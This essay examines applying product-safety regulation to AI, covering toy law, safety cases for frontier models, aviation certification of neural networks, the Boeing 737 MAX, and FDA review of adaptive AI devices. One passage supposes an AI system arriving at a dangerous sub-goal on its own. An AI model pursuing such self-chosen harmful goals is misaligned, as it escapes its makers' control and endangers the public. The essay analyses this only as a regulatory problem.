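# Regulating AI as an Engineered Product: Testing, Documentation and Audit

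## What regulators ask of engineered products, and the proposal to ask it of AI

Product-safety regulation governs which manufactured goods a company may sell and what the company owes the public afterwards. It covers toys, kettles, lifts, cars, pacemakers and airliners. The details differ considerably between sectors, but most of these laws require the maker to find out how the product could hurt someone, test it, keep a written record and act when something goes wrong. They also give somebody other than the maker the power to inspect the work.

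In recent years researchers, officials and some AI companies have proposed imposing the same duties on firms that build AI systems. They argue that makers of dangerous products must show that their products are acceptably safe, and that some AI systems are dangerous products or soon will be, so their makers should have to do the same. The value of this conclusion depends on what showing safety involves, which an ordinary toy can illustrate.

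### A toy from design to recall

A toy such as a stuffed bear for two-year-olds, with plastic eyes and a battery-powered sound box, is subject to one of two European Union laws, depending on when it reaches the market. *Directive 2009/48/EC on the safety of toys* (2009) applies before 1 August 2030, and *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 on the safety of toys* (2025) applies from that date. A toy goes through much the same stages under both, but the regulation describes them more fully.

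The maker starts with a safety assessment at the design stage, listing the hazards the bear might present (chemical, mechanical, electrical, fire, hygiene and so on) and estimating how much a child could be exposed to each. The maker must consider use "as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind the behaviour of children", and so cannot excuse a loose eye on the grounds that children aren't supposed to chew it.

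Regulators turn these worries into pass-or-fail tests. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tests for choking hazards with a small cylinder about as wide as the fully expanded throat of a child under three. Under the rule in the CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*, a toy for that age group fails if any piece of it fits entirely inside the cylinder, uncompressed, in any orientation. This includes pieces that break off when a laboratory simulates a child's use and abuse of the toy. The CPSC's *Toy Safety* covers some forty other headings of ASTM F963, an industry standard that Congress made mandatory in 2008. For example, the seams of a stuffed toy must not rip during testing, and a loose magnet small enough to fit in the cylinder must have a flux index, a measure of its strength, below 50.

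All of this goes into the technical file, which shows how the maker designed and tested the product and why the maker found it acceptable. For the bear, the European Union will require a list of components, materials and chemical substances, the safety assessment, the test reports and the addresses of the factories. The maker keeps the file for ten years. An inspector who finds the bear in a shop can demand the file, normally within 30 days. If the maker does not produce a proper one, the authority can order an outside body to test the bear again at the maker's expense.

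The EU and the US differ on when a toy needs outside checking. In the EU, the maker may assess the bear alone if it has followed official European standards covering every relevant hazard. Otherwise, a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the job, must examine the design. American law requires an outside laboratory to test nearly every children's product, whether or not the maker has followed standards. The CPSC accepts more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*. After the laboratory tests the bear, the firm itself signs a certificate, which must include seven elements set by the CPSC, such as the rules the toy meets, the date and place of manufacture, and the laboratory's name. If the maker later switches to a different plastic for the eyes, it must have the changed part tested again and issue a new certificate. Even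 an unchanged bear needs periodic tests for as long as production continues.

Once children have the bear, the rules require companies to track or report problems with it. The new EU regulation obliges makers to publish a channel for complaints, investigate the complaints and keep a register of them. The 2009 directive let makers decide whether the risk called for a register. In the United States, a company must report a suspected hazard to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if nobody has been hurt. If it cannot tell whether the information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The agency's staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report". The reporting duty also covers hazards that the tests leave out. Balloons, for instance, are exempt from the small-parts ban and carry a warning label instead, but a company must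 still report a serious choking incident with a latex balloon.

Correction is the last stage. A maker can bring the toy into compliance with the rules, withdraw it (stop stock in the supply chain from reaching buyers) or recall it (get it back from people who already own it). Many American reports lead to no corrective action because the staff conclude the defect does not create a substantial hazard.

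The later stages guard against careless firms and also catch failures of the tests themselves. The European Union notes in the preamble to its new toy regulation that some toys met every specific safety requirement when they went on sale but still turned out to endanger children. The law therefore keeps a general safety requirement in addition to the specific ones, and inspectors may act against a toy that meets all the specific ones. The European Union also concedes in the preamble that many unsafe and non-compliant toys remain on its market, which shows that even rules for a product as simple as a toy need enforcement.

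### Who checks, and when

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. Regulators divide this checking among the maker, outsiders and the state in several ways, four of which matter for AI.

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | What the maker needs before selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's declaration (self-certification) | The maker; the regulator may check later | Before sale, with inspections afterwards | Its own signed statement |
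| Third-party certification | A body independent of maker and buyer | Before sale | That body's certificate |
| Type approval | A public authority | Before sale, once for each design | The authority's approval, which covers every copy of the design |
| Approval regulation | A regulator, using the results of tests the law requires | Before release | A decision that the regulator can refuse to give |

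These categories are less distinct than a table makes them look. The American toy regime is a hybrid, since an outside body runs the tests and the firm makes the declaration. When a European notified body examines the bear's design, lawyers call it "EU-type examination", which sounds like type approval. But it belongs under third-party certification, because the maker picks the body and no public authority rules on the design. Type approval and approval regulation also overlap. Approval regulation is distinctive in combining compulsory tests with the power to refuse a product because of the results. New medicines are the familiar example. This arrangement depends on its own conditions, the first being that the regulator has reason to trust the tests.

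Toys must be tested, but no government body in Europe or America approves them before they go on sale. The law can therefore require extensive testing without requiring approval, and a proposal to "test AI like other products" leaves open which of the four its supporter means. Supporters can cite product law whether they want developers to publish a declaration or a regulator to hold a veto.

Rules also differ in whether they apply to the product, the maker's process or the firm. The small-parts limit applies to the product, so anyone with a toy bear and a cylinder can check it without trusting the maker or knowing anything about the factory. The duties to carry out a safety assessment and to have procedures that keep production consistent apply to the maker's process. Other rules apply to the firm. For example, American employers in the consumer-product business may not retaliate against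 a worker who reports a violation, whichever product the report concerns.

Rules on process and on the firm are useful where nobody can directly measure the finished product's safety. They are also easier to satisfy without improving safety, because a maker can complete every required step and still produce a dangerous product. In AI, a ban on releasing a model that gives usable help with a biological weapon would be a rule on the product. A duty to run a set of evaluations (structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do) before release is a rule on the process. A duty to have a company-wide policy on severe risks, with named people responsible for it, is a rule on the firm.

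### The safety case

Some industries ask the maker for a safety case instead of a checklist. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has four parts: the scope in which the argument holds, the objective, the argument and the evidence. Suppose the bear's sound box has a rechargeable battery. The scope might be indoor use with the supplied charger, and the objective that the bear's surface never gets hot enough to burn a child. The maker could argue that the cell stays cool in normal charging and that, if it fails, a cut-off breaks the circuit before the heat reaches the fur. The evidence would be temperature records and tests with deliberately damaged cells. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the case, perhaps by asking what happens when a parent uses a phone charger.

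The most developed proposal to apply this to AI comes from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the paper, safety cases arose in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics concluded that fixed design rules did not push companies to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

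Their example is an AI model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm. As evidence, the developer offers a study of the possible risks, expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, and test results indicating that the model lacks them. The case also includes a margin for improvements after release, and the developer must write a new case once those improvements use up the margin.

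Buhl and colleagues offer this as a sketch and do not claim that such a case would be sound. Its weak point is that no capability test measures a probability of one in ten million, so the developer has to get from "the model failed these tests" to that number entirely by argument. An argument from incapability also stops holding as models improve. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause harm, which is much harder.

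Safety cases also have critics in the older industries that use them, who say they can give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. That seems a reason to treat a safety case as a useful way to lay out a claim, but to be cautious about treating its existence as proof.

### Carrying the duties over to AI

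Product law puts the burden on the maker for a practical reason. The European Union considers a toy's manufacturer best placed to assess it because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. This reasoning partly applies to AI. A developer knows far more about its model than any customer or official does, and it controls the access needed for a proper test. But its knowledge is less complete than a toymaker's. A toymaker can list every material in a toy and explain what each is for. Developers can describe how they trained a model, but nobody can yet explain what is inside it in that way. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known way to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

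Much depends on the type of AI. Many products use AI as a component with a specific job, such as spotting a tumour on a scan or keeping a car in its lane. The maker of such a component can state its operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work and for which the maker has tested it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. People use the same chatbot for homework, legal letters, computer code and questions about their medication.

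In a 2023 article for the defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET, T. Charles Clancy of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, distinguished AI components from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Clancy wanted components to be tested and validated under the regulators who already oversee the industry concerned. For large language models, Clancy focused on the people who misuse them and on hardening the systems those people might attack, but also recommended written "assurance cases", which are similar to safety cases, before deployment.

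The half of the proposal about components is hard to dispute, because a medical regulator knows how much harm a missed tumour does. The half about language models looks weaker. Clancy considered that an AI system might arrive at a dangerous sub-goal by itself, judged malicious users at least as likely a source of such goals, and prescribed the same remedies for both. But holding the user to account does nothing when no user chose the goal. If anyone is responsible in that case, it is presumably the maker, which again raises the question of what the maker could have tested.

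The two kinds of AI can also occur in one product, for example if the bear's sound box contains a general-purpose language model that chats with its owner. The new European Union regulation sets no particular requirements for hazards that come from AI in toys and leaves those to the EU's AI Act, though the toymaker's own safety assessment must still consider the special vulnerability of children. The bear's eyes must still undergo a small-parts test, but no equivalent test exists for its conversation. American toymakers may rely on a supplier's test reports for a component if they take due care. The same rule could conceivably apply to a language model, but the supplier would have tested the model for general use, and probably not for conversation with a two-year-old.

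How far the product approach works for AI therefore depends on three questions, and the answers differ across the rules for aircraft, medical devices, cars and AI itself.

A regulator can test whether parts of a toy bear could choke a child by using a cylinder sized to a child's throat. A lane-keeping system may also offer something definite to test, but there is no agreed way to measure "safe conversation."

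Tests don't always predict how a product will behave in use. Laboratories try to reproduce what children do to toys and usually come close enough, but some toys that passed still proved dangerous. An AI model open to millions of people will receive requests that no tester thought of.

**Can the check be repeated as fast as the system changes?** Toy regulation moves slowly, which mostly works because toys change slowly. The current American version of ASTM F963 applies to toys made after 20 April 2024, and the previous version had stood since February 2018. A European type-examination certificate can run for five years before its compulsory review. But the company behind the talking bear could replace the language model in every bear it has sold, and do so overnight. The new EU regulation covers digital changes made to a toy after sale. It treats a change as substantial if the manufacturer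 had not planned for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Whoever makes a substantial change and puts the toy back on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. An engineer can often tell from the drawings whether a new battery would make a toy more hazardous, but for a new language model somebody would have to run the tests again.

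## Aircraft certification and machine-learned components

An airliner needs type approval from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the approval covers the software on board. Regulators and manufacturers have developed methods over decades for checking software that people write. Many of these methods fail for software that learns from examples, and replacements are still being developed.

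### From a hazard to a line of code

Certification starts before anyone writes code. Engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed, or acted when it should not. The more severe the effect, the less often the failure is allowed to happen and the more rigorously the developer must work on any software involved.

| Severity of the failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level |
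|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (normally loss of the aircraft) | One in a billion | A |
| Hazardous (serious or fatal injury to a few people) | One in 10 million | B |
| Major (much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries) | One in 100,000 | C |
| Minor (slightly heavier workload) | One in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The permitted failure rate applies to the whole system. For a pump or a sensor, engineers can estimate the rate from records of how often similar parts broke. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out, and it fails again whenever the circumstances that expose the mistake recur. Nobody has a good way to estimate a software failure rate as low as one in a billion, so the authorities accept rigorous development in place of a measured rate. The industry standard DO-178C (2011), which both the FAA and EASA accept, defines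 this rigour as a set of objectives that a developer must meet, 71 at level A and 26 at level D.

Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that the central idea is traceability in both directions between requirements and code. For example, a horn might be required to sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers turn this system requirement into a software requirement, then into a detailed one that names the inputs and the comparison, then into code, and they write tests for the requirements. A reviewer can also start from any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. If the developer can't name one, the line is "extraneous code" and counts against certification even if it works perfectly.

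The developer also records which parts of the code run during the tests. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. At level A, the tests must show that each condition, here the altitude and the position of the gear, can change the outcome by itself.

All this is good evidence that software meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. Whether they are right depends mainly on the earlier work on hazards and system design.

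### Why a trained network breaks the chain

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer examine what happens to the usual certification evidence when the component is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as people who would like to get such a component approved.

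The first difficulty is writing the detailed requirements. An engineer can require a network to detect the runway but cannot specify which patterns of pixels make a runway, which is why a network is used. The training images serve as the detailed requirements instead. If they include no snow, the network in effect has no requirement about snow, and a reviewer won't find the gap by reading a specification.

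Requirements tracing also fails for a neural network. A developer can trace the short, ordinary program that runs the network like any other code. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. A reviewer therefore can't pick out behaviour that no requirement calls for.

Measuring test coverage is nearly worthless for a neural network that processes images, because practically every neuron takes part in processing every image, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. Test results are also harder to extend to new cases. An engineer who has read the code for a warning horn knows that it treats 480 feet like 490, but a network that recognises a runway in one image may miss it in another that looks much the same to a person.

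Developers train a neural network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on the less powerful ones in an aircraft. The conversion can slightly change its behaviour, so tests of the original network don't establish how the installed one will behave.

Machine-learned components are difficult to certify because no one can work out their outputs from a written requirement. People often blame randomness instead. The standards body EUROCAE, on the page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, and Zietsman argues along similar lines. That description fits a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance, but a fixed network in a cockpit will normally give the same output for the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable in the statistical sense.

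### Learning assurance

EASA's response, which it calls "learning assurance", is to check the learning process as well as the software it produces. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an early paper in which the agency proposed to shift its attention to the data, the training and the verification of both. EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on data it has never seen. EASA's fullest account of the approach issued in final form is a 283-page concept paper from March 2024, in which the agency describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance.

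In rough outline, the developer of the runway finder would first declare an operational domain, perhaps paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. It would then set requirements for the data: the images must cover that domain, the labels must be correct, and the final test images must be separate from the training images. After training, the developer freezes the network and estimates, with a stated bound, how well its performance will carry over to new images (generalisation). It also tests whether noise, blur or unusual conditions degrade the network's performance (robustness), and shows that the network still behaves as well after conversion to the aircraft's computer. Once the system is in service, somebody must record data and watch for declining performance or conditions that have drifted from those in the training set.

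A change to the onboard computer calls for a new analysis of which evidence is still valid. The FAA plans to begin with networks that do not change after deployment, while medical-device regulators already approve some changes in advance.

Showing that tests cover a declared domain is much harder than declaring it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, note that EASA requires complete coverage but that engineers have no standard method for demonstrating it. Their example is an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. This gives more than six million combinations, before counting the system's previous advice. The team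 had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, too few to cover them all.

The team removes combinations that physics rules out or makes harmless. For example, two aircraft can't collide if they are seconds from passing each other and far apart in altitude. This cuts the number of combinations by about 60%, and the method lists the gaps that remain. But the team counts a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and concedes that this doesn't guarantee correct behaviour there. Covering a camera's inputs would be even harder, because a runway's appearance doesn't come as four or five numbers.

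### How far the rules have got

EASA classifies AI by how much people are involved, using a scale separate from software levels A to E. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

EASA's first formal proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and, EASA says, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and is deliberately generic. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving toward those requirements in September 2026.

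The technical guidance has moved faster. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

Manufacturers also need an agreed standard for AI, as they have for conventional software in DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International has worked on AI since 2019 and is drafting one, ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gives a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed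 afterwards, and only up to software level C.

EASA likewise said it would at first refuse machine learning in level A and B components. In the United States, the FAA has worked from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. It chose this function because a bad suggestion would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is classified as level D. Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Researchers have shown that the usual processes can extend to level C for a few applications, such as reading runway signs. The approved route is at level D, the draft standard stops at level C, and machine learning remains excluded from functions whose failure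 could destroy an aircraft.

The two authorities also disagree about what to check. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and says too little about the finished network. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then to show that the installed system meets them. I see this as the old choice between regulating the process and regulating the product, made harder because nobody has fully worked out how to measure a neural network.

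### What testing alone can show

If engineers can't inspect the network's reasoning, they could run it for a long time and count the failures. If the system has a probability p of failing in any given hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester who has seen n hours without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per hour.

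To support a failure rate of one per billion hours, the tester needs three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Lower levels require far less testing. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, the rate for a major failure, takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 copies running for a year. A rate of one per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours, which one copy can complete in about four months. EASA is cautious because operating experience is limited and accepted methods are lacking, but levels A and B would also require too many hours of testing to be feasible.

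Even these figures are optimistic. The test hours must resemble real service, and a hundred approaches to the same airport on one sunny afternoon are hardly a hundred independent trials. A simulator can run faster than real time, but the result also depends on how accurate the simulator is. Strictly speaking, the count of test hours starts again after every change to the network.

Testing can't show that conventional software meets the required failure rate either, so DO-178C relies on requirements, traces and reviews. These provide weaker evidence for a trained network, whose developer still can't demonstrate the required rate by testing.

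### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to learn more from each test. A public authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. For a car's emergency braking camera, ε might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer would then have to show that the failure rate within that range is no higher than δ.

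The measurement uses an existing tool called RoMA. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and transforms them if they do not. If the bell curve fits, RoMA calculates how much of it lies beyond the point of failure. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. The system passes if this bound does not exceed δ.

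Failures are rare, so estimating their probability by counting them takes many trials. RoMA instead uses how close each trial came to failing, so it can estimate a very small probability from a modest number of trials. The estimate then depends on whether the scores follow a normal curve in a region where the tester has almost no data. On that curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 10,000 will usually contain nothing beyond four. The scores can therefore pass a test for normality and still depart from the curve in the tail used for the estimate.

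RoMA's published results are encouraging, with errors of up to 1%. That is fine for many purposes, but an error of 1% is ten million times larger than one in a billion. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where a slower method can calculate the exact answer, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of it and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of language models on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in that test often failed the normality check, so the formal guarantee no longer applied even though the estimates were good.

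The margin for sampling error causes a more basic problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from the true value. They note that developers can also use the inequality to calculate in advance how many images they need for a δ of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Testing that many images would take about 73 years at a billion images a second. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but at this δ it is far more demanding than counting failure-free hours.

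The calculation also excludes some failures. It averages only over images that the network classified correctly when undisturbed, so a pedestrian the network misses in a clear image doesn't count. The method assumes natural disturbances and doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε, and random sampling may miss a narrow but dangerous weakness. The braking example sets a target of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among glare, scratches and noise, but includes no measured failure rate for a braking system.

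I think the proposal is more useful for thresholds nearer one in a hundred. Unlike most current AI rules, it would make a regulator state publicly how much failure it accepts, and it would let an outside laboratory repeat the test after each update without seeing inside the model.

Developers don't need statistics when they already know the right answer for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, work with collision-avoidance logic stored as a table too large for current aircraft computers. They train a network to imitate the table, check it against every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small backup table, which the system consults first. The networks in the best designs got at least 97% of entries right, and adding the backup made the system correct for every entry in the original table. The method doesn't extend to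 recognising runways or pedestrians, because no such table exists for those tasks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both DO-178C and a statistical certificate start from a judgement about what could go wrong and how serious it would be. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, that judgement was mistaken and the manufacturer's own staff did much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, the pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

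American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. New York City's audits of hiring software raise a similar problem. The FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit of such employees, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. There are decent reasons to delegate. The FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft, and Boeing's engineers knew the design best.

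In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and counteract it within seconds. This rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a confusing series of warnings.

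Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS much stronger, increasing how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, including at low speed. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, and that the certification documents contained no evaluation of it as a complete function. The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 described a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew of this but did not tell the agency. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training.

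Monitoring after release did not make up for these failures. The committee reported that after the first crash an FAA analysis projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, but the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to return in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It activates only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can overpower it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit. Before delegating the check on a critical design feature,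 it must also validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature.

Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Their source is a 2011 paper by the computer scientist John Rushby, published seven years before the Lion Air crash. The claim still holds if "failure" means code that departs from its requirements. The inquiries found no such coding error: the software received a high reading from a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down, as Boeing had specified. But that is a narrow meaning of failure, and the record doesn't support Levy and Perl's broader statement that the standard requires a demonstration of correct function "under all foreseeable conditions", because a faulty sensor was foreseeable.

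A developer that misjudges the human role in abnormal conditions, as Boeing did with MCAS, could get a dangerous network through the new rules. EASA now tells regulators to ask whether that role is realistic, but the draft standard's limit at level C depends on the hazard rating. Boeing originally rated an MCAS failure as "major", which corresponds to level C, so a machine-learned version with the same rating would fall within the standard's scope.

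## Medical device review and AI that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised its first AI device in 1995 and has since let more than 1,600 onto the market. It judges them largely by how they perform on patients' data and, unlike aviation authorities reviewing conventional software, doesn't ask makers to trace each output back to a written requirement. It also lets some makers retrain their software after approval without applying again.

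### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in class I, most software that reads scans is in class II, and implanted pacemakers are in class III. Many class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Almost all other devices go through one of three review routes.

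The FDA's public list held 1,614 AI devices after its update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The guide also gives the number of devices on each regulatory route.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, where a similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
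| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective, given the controls the FDA sets for its type | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The device is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence, normally including clinical studies | 21 (1.3%) |

In a 510(k) application, the maker picks a device already legally on the market, the "predicate", and shows that the new one has the same intended use. The technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions about safety and effectiveness. For software that flags possible bleeding in the brain, the maker might run it on several hundred stored scans and show that it is about as accurate as an earlier product. The maker doesn't have to show that patients do better or try the software on new patients. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, counting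 only its own review time, but the median total wait for AI devices in 2025 was 142 days.

The De Novo route is for a device with no predicate. LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, took this route in 2018 as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. Its maker ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, and the system correctly identified about 87% of those with eye damage and 90% of those without it. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate, so a competitor can follow by 510(k), possibly with less evidence.

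Of the three routes, premarket approval is the closest to the review of new drugs, which some researchers propose as a model for frontier AI, but few AI devices go through it. The FDA can refuse a device on any of the routes, so all of them count as approval regulation, but for 96% of AI devices it bases its decision on a comparison with an older product.

FDA authorisations of AI medical devices rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025, and about three-quarters of those in the first half of 2026 were in radiology. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA compiles its list of these devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list isn't comprehensive.

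### Approving a change before the maker makes it

A maker that significantly changes a device normally needs a new authorisation. This rule suits a hip implant better than a classifier that could improve every few months as more scans come in. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The agency authorised the first such plans in 2020, and Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022.

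FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of such a plan. The current edition (2025) keeps them.

The plan opens with a description of modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The changes may improve accuracy through retraining, add sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates but advises makers to limit how far these can go.

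The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers how the maker will collect and separate data, retrain the model, test its performance against pass marks, and deliver the update to users. The maker must set the pass marks before seeing any results.

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the tests control those risks. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another, since updates that are harmless on their own could conceivably cause harm in combination.

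Suppose the brain-bleed software is authorised for CT scanners from two manufacturers, and its maker wants to add a third. The new scanner produces slightly different images, so the network may need retraining. In its plan, the maker could promise to:

1. collect scans from the new machine at several hospitals, have specialists label them, and keep every patient used for testing out of the training data;
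2. retrain the network by the method in the protocol, then freeze it;
3. test it once on the reserved scans, requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of real bleeds it flags) to reach 90%, with a similar requirement for false alarms;
4. repeat the test on the two older scanners, to check that the network hasn't got worse there;
5. release the update with new labelling that tells hospitals what changed, and watch the results.

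Whether the network passes depends on the number of bleeds in the test as well as the share it finds. If it finds 282 of 300 bleeds, its sensitivity is 94% and the lower end of the confidence interval is about 90.7%, so it passes. If it finds 94 of 100, the sensitivity is the same but the lower end falls to about 87.5%, so it fails. The maker can't release the failed version under the plan, though it can keep selling the old one. It also can't lower the pass mark to 85% after seeing the result, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

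The maker also needs a new submission for most changes the plan doesn't list, if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The device must keep its intended use, so a maker couldn't use a plan to turn software that flags scans for a radiologist into software that diagnoses patients by itself. The FDA generally wants the device to be used for the same patients and conditions too, because it finds changes to these hard to assess in advance. A maker that departs from its plan risks having its device treated as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to the device being seized.

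The rules also limit how far standards can drift through successive comparisons. A competitor using an updated device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker later changed under a plan. The changed version becomes eligible only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised through De Novo. The new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker kept test patients out of the training data and checked subgroups to make sure the update was no worse than the old version.

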